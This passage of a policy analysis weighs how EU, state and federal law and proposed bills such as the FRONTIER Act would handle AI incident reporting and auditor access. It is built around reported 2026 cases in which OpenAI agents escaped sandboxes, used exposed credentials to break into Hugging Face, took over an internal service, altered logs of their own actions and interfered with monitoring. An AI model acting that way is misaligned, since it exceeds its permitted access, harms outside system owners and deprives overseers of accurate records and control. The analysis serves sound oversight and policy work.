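The EU AI Act's general definition is also hard to apply here, because the harm to Hugging Face's property may not have been "serious". The voluntary code, which OpenAI signed, is clearer. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, so the deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI could object that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption might cover the internal research model, but it is a weak argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI's later report to EU regulators about the German wiki also suggests that it accepts some duty to report what its agents do in training and testing. EU law therefore probably required a report to the AI Office, though OpenAI could contest this.

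A more recent case might fit SB 53 better. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally could interfere with its monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply, and a committee could ask OpenAI whether it told the Office of Emergency Services.

The federal government may be building its own reporting system. According to Infobae, a task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. It is unclear how the task force defines an incident or what law, if any, backs the order.

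### A foreign legislature's reach

Australia's Parliament held a hearing in October 2026, after the breach of the Medicare portal. Its committees can order witnesses to attend and produce documents, and either house can fine a company up to A$25,000 for contempt, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An Australian summons also has little force over staff and records in California. Most of what an Australian committee can learn from OpenAI's US headquarters therefore depends on the company's cooperation, as it did for Casar.

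Such a hearing can still help Congress. Australia publishes transcripts of its public committee hearings, so congressional staff can compare anything OpenAI said there with its replies to Hawley and Blumenthal. The Australian government, as the affected party, also has records of what OpenAI told it and when.

### Getting the material to Congress

Congress has a fairly strong claim to the FTC's files. The confidentiality rules in the FTC Act do not prevent disclosure to either house or to a committee or subcommittee, though the FTC must notify the company if the material is marked confidential. The provision doesn't mention individual members, so Casar would again need a chair's support. The FTC could also resist while its investigation is open. Chris Mufarrige, a nominee to the commission who already runs its consumer protection work, told senators who asked about Google at his confirmation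 hearing that he could not discuss non-public investigations. A formal committee request would be harder to refuse, though the Senate could not use its civil enforcement statute against the FTC.

The states have more discretion. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but doesn't require it to. Attorney General Bonta might welcome an ally in Congress. Forcing an unwilling state to hand over its investigative files would raise constitutional questions that no committee needs to take on. Congress has no right to the EU's files.

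It is usually simpler to go back to the company. A committee could ask OpenAI for:

- everything it has produced to Alabama, California and the FTC about AI incidents, with the privilege logs;
- the list behind the figure of more than 80 losses of control;
- every incident report it has filed with the EU, California or the federal task force.

OpenAI could hardly call producing the documents burdensome, because it has already collected them and its lawyers have reviewed them. It also couldn't claim that nobody outside the company may see them. If OpenAI gave California a figure it withheld from Congress, the committee could ask why.

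The public would still see very little. It learned of the 80 incidents because Bonta put the number in a lawsuit; no law required OpenAI to publish it. The first annual summary under SB 53 will be anonymised, and it may omit the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI decided that the break-in was not a critical safety incident.

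## Writing incident reporting and auditor access into law

Congress could require frontier developers to report safety incidents and admit outside investigators, but by early December 2026 it had passed no such law. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI, found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January.

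### The proposals

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license private evaluators. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, so some details may change.

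| Proposal | Approach to incidents and access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Reports within 72 hours; licensed evaluators with access to records | In House committees; revised text promised |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Mandatory federal testing of advanced models | Pending in the Senate |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Federal standards for agents, including tamper-proof logs | Pending in the House |
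| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A pause on advanced development until a federal regulator is in place | Pending in both houses |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | An initial report, then supplements | Not passed |
| OpenAI's September call | National rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting | A company position, not a bill |

The September 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part. Blumenthal told OpenAI that the July incident showed the need for the bill's mandatory auditing. But the ban applies to release, and most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed congressional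 leaders in September to hold a vote on their AI bill.

Hawley also wants companies to pay for harm when they design agents recklessly, and he objects to AI companies helping to write the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful. But a lawsuit starts only after someone has been harmed and knows whom to sue, so lawsuits are a poor way to learn about near misses.

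The Sanders and Casar bill is mainly about stopping development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill's criteria for superintelligence, which include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. The July agents had some of that ability, so whether the bill would cover similar systems depends on how the criteria combine. The pause might make some incidents less likely, but Congress would still need rules on incident reporting and auditor access for existing models.

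OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", Business Standard reports. The company had already published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Its support for incident reporting is welcome, but the list in Business Standard leaves open who would choose the assessors and what they could see. The company's interests and those of Congress are most likely to differ on these points.

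Senate leaders also discussed their own bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The talks had stalled by late September, Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

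### What triggers a report

A law can require a report when a model causes harm, behaves in a specified way or crosses a specified boundary. A harm threshold keeps the number of reports low but leaves out near misses, and California's version may also leave out the Hugging Face incident. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same four categories of incident as California's law, except that a loss of control counts even if nobody is killed or injured.

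That is a large improvement, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". OpenAI told California it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, so it might owe more than 80 reports, or it might argue that it never loses control of agents it can switch off. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework adds failures of critical safeguards to the list of reportable incidents. But it covers only "material" incidents, which gives developers a lot of discretion over what to report.

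It is easier to establish whether an agent entered someone else's computer system without permission. The permission should come from the system's owner, because if the developer's permission were enough, a company could reduce the number of incidents it must report by giving its agents looser instructions. However, this trigger misses whatever agents do on the developer's own systems.

### How soon, and to whom

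The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The 72-hour clock starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. This is better than starting it when the company concludes that one occurred, because a company can delay its conclusion. A drafter should also specify whose knowledge counts. By OpenAI's account, its incident-response leaders did not know in early July about a message board that another team had seen in May. The law could start the clock when any employee or contractor learns the facts.

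Fast reports will contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first notice did. The Office of Representative Moran describes a sensible remedy, in which developers file an initial report and supplement it as they learn more. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports but sets no deadline for doing so. A second report after 30 days would probably be enough for most incidents.

Who receives the reports matters as much as when they are due. A single federal office can build expertise, but it can also neglect its work or come under political pressure. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains an earlier draft and argues that this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

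Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get only one anonymised summary a year from the Under Secretary, starting in 2028. A committee investigating a particular incident would still have to write letters or issue subpoenas. A better law would let committees see individual reports on request. It would also make developers warn the organisation whose systems their agents entered, which the Act doesn't do.

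Anyone, including an employee, could also file a report confidentially. The researchers who found the German wiki could have used this route. But the Under Secretary would not have to review these reports, only those from developers, and the bill would not protect employees from being fired for filing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) slightly overstates the problem when it complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue.

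### Who picks and pays the investigator

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each hire an evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary. This puts the cost on the companies and lets evaluators compete on skill. But evaluators might also compete on leniency, since a developer can hire someone else next time. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of an evaluator that approved inadequate safeguards, but might hesitate if only a few had licences.

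The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a serious incident, which is the closest the bill comes to a real investigation. But the assessment could be done by the developer's existing evaluator, which may have approved the safeguards that failed. It would be safer for the agency to appoint a different evaluator and recover the cost from the developer.

The Senate negotiators considered government auditors, who would have no client to please. But government auditors would be harder to recruit, and a president who opposed the law could leave the posts empty. An agency that appoints private investigators from a standing list seems to be the best compromise.

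### What the investigator may see and query

METR and Redwood Research saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limit on that access. An investigator with those rights could read the June and July tickets and question the people who wrote them.

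The bill's access right has two weaknesses. It covers whatever is "reasonably necessary" to assess the developer's safeguards, and a company's lawyers could argue that a particular ticket isn't. It also doesn't expressly let evaluators run experiments on a model. To avoid another dispute like the one over OpenAI's internal model, a drafter should add "including the right to query any model involved". Querying a model could be expensive, and dangerous if the model is good at hacking, so the developer should be able to insist on supervision.

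The bill lets developers restrict note-taking and copying during its separate annual audits. Those limits may be tolerable for an auditor reading a policy document, but they would severely hinder someone reading 1,300 transcripts.

Access to records is also less useful if they are hard to understand. Blumenthal writes that OpenAI described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". A law could require developers to tell the agency when a new model's reasoning becomes harder to read.

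### How long to keep records

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to keep assessment reports and their supporting materials for five years. It would impose no general duty to keep transcripts, alerts or staff messages, so a developer could lawfully delete these records before anyone realised they mattered. OpenAI says it wiped one message board on 6 July, five days before the attack.

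The Stop Rogue AI Act would do more to secure the logs themselves. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to write standards covering tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of agents. Such logs would have been useful in July, when some agents altered records of their own actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push new federal contractors to follow them. They are aimed at organisations that deploy agents, and it is unclear how far they would cover a developer's tests.

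Storage is a weak excuse for deleting test records. If 10,000 transcripts averaged five million tokens at about four bytes each, they would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training runs can produce far more text. A reasonable rule might require keeping all test transcripts for one year, anything connected to an incident for five years, and a sample of everything else.

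### Who may redact, and what the public sees

The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact the public version of an assessment for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but they must describe and justify what they remove. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general considers a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original. The evaluator would also submit its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and certify that the report omits nothing material. OpenAI, by contrast, commented on four drafts of the outside investigators' report.

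This is a good system with some gaps. Congressional committees, victims and the evaluators can't ask for a review. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds that a redaction was unjustified. It should require the developer to publish the missing text within a fixed period.

The public would see only what the Under Secretary includes in the anonymised summary of incident reports. Anonymity might encourage companies to report, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would either guess which one was involved or learn almost nothing. A short notice naming the developer, published once the victim has secured its systems, would be more useful.

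### The voluntary alternatives

In September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI describes its measures as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord could get auditors into companies sooner than a law would, but an auditor who finds that a company has broken it has nowhere to take the complaint.

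The developers have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company for a long period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed Anthropic to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the message board in May, when an annual auditor would not have been there. However, a company that can choose its evaluators and end their contracts has a lot of influence over them.

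How useful this is will depend on the terms. A committee should ask both companies whether their evaluators can see security alerts as they arrive, speak to Congress without permission and publish any disagreement. The companies' promises may have a little legal force, since the FTC could treat ignoring a public commitment as deceptive.

### One design applied to the Hugging Face incident

Suppose a law with three parts had been in force since the start of May 2026. A developer that learns its agents entered an outside system without the owner's permission must report the incident within 72 hours. An agency then appoints an investigator and sets the scope of the investigation. The developer may redact the public report but must log each redaction and the reason for it.

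| Fact | When the public learned it | When the agency would have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed internet access, which a team saw around 26 May | 26 August | About 29 May, if the team saw agents using someone else's credential; otherwise no report due |
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal service, found on 5 July | 26 August | No report due, because the service was OpenAI's own |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 23 July at the latest |
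| The July message board | 5 August | 23 July, if the form asked how the agents coordinated |
| German wiki | 4 September | Possibly 25 June |
| Medicare portal | Week of 21 September | 13 September at the latest |

Like the state deadlines, this deadline would not have led to an earlier announcement of the main break-in. The report's contents would have mattered more than the deadline. If the report had to include earlier alerts from the same test, the agency would have learned of the 27 June and 5 July alerts by 23 July, 34 days before the public did.

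The best chance of an early warning was in May. If anyone at OpenAI noticed then that agents were using exposed Hugging Face credentials, a reporting law would have given the agency a report six weeks before the attack. The agency would still have had to act on it, and an official might well have filed a one-page report about a stray credential without following up.

The wiki entry is speculative because it assumes that someone at OpenAI stopped the activity on 22 June. OpenAI could object that anyone may edit a public wiki, so its agents needed no permission. A drafter could address that objection by making any escape from a sandbox reportable, which would also cover the May internet access. To cover the takeover of 5 July, the law would also have to include attacks on the developer's own systems.

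An appointed investigator would probably have started no sooner than METR and Redwood Research did on 29 July. But the agency could have included the June alerts, the July restart and the 19 July attack in the investigation. The work would have taken much longer than six days, so the public might have waited until October or later for a fuller report.

The redaction log would have listed the seventy or so missing reasoning excerpts, the missing details of the main model's training and each missing number. OpenAI might at first have given "intellectual property" as the reason for every redaction, but a committee could then have challenged specific redactions, even though it still couldn't have read the removed material.

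None of this helps if nobody inside the company has noticed the incident. It would not have warned Hugging Face during the attack or helped Anthropic learn of its own break-ins sooner.

Developers also need a legal duty to search for incidents. They could check their agents' network logs every month for connections that the test did not allow, and report how many runs they checked. Anthropic disclosed its three cases a week after it began its review, so such searches seem practical. They would still miss anything the agents had kept out of the logs.

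### Objections

A broad reporting trigger could give a small office more trivial cases than it can handle, but the available figures suggest the load would be manageable. If all of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control had happened in one year, it would have filed fewer than two reports a week. Anthropic's review found only about one break-in per 47,000 runs. Developers could also report minor cases in a monthly batch. Investigations cost more, but the $400,000 of computing that METR and Redwood Research used is 0.004% of the $10 billion in AI spending that puts a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Staff time would add to that, but probably not enough to make the cost unmanageable.

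**Theft from the recipient.** The risk of theft is a stronger objection. The FRONTIER Act would have developers send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of what they publish, and evaluators would send their full assessments. An office with files from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill restricts access to incident reports to staff who need them, but collecting less would be safer. Officials could read transcripts and descriptions of unpatched flaws on the developer's premises and keep only a short report of their own.

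Few people can investigate AI incidents, and many of them already work for developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. The July bill omitted both, and its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. It would let evaluators hire subcontractors and have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether there were enough evaluators. Those provisions might reveal a shortage but wouldn't end it. Congress should restore the money, and the agency should spend it on a few thorough investigations instead of many shallow ones.

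Trump has resisted new rules for AI partly because of competition with China, and Axios reports that US officials urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach. Competition is a strong objection to the Sanders and Casar pause but a much weaker one to incident reporting, because developers can keep training models while they file reports. Reuters reports that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race. Chinese developers could learn something from published reports, which is a reason to redact them carefully.

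The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the Act would override. Developers would follow one set of rules, which state attorneys general could help enforce. The Act would leave generally applicable laws in place, so Alabama's consumer-protection subpoena and California's lawsuit could probably go ahead.

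Congress risks replacing working state laws with a federal office that barely functions. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the earlier draft should not pass without a narrower override of state law and stronger federal powers. The July bill partly met these conditions. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that supports mandatory audits, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. Lawmakers still disagree about whether to override state law at all.

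Some compromise is likely, because Democrats can't pass a law alone. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto if every senator voted. If winning those votes requires preempting state reporting laws, the preemption should take effect only once the federal system is running, so that developers keep reporting to the states until then. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days just to set up a way to receive reports.
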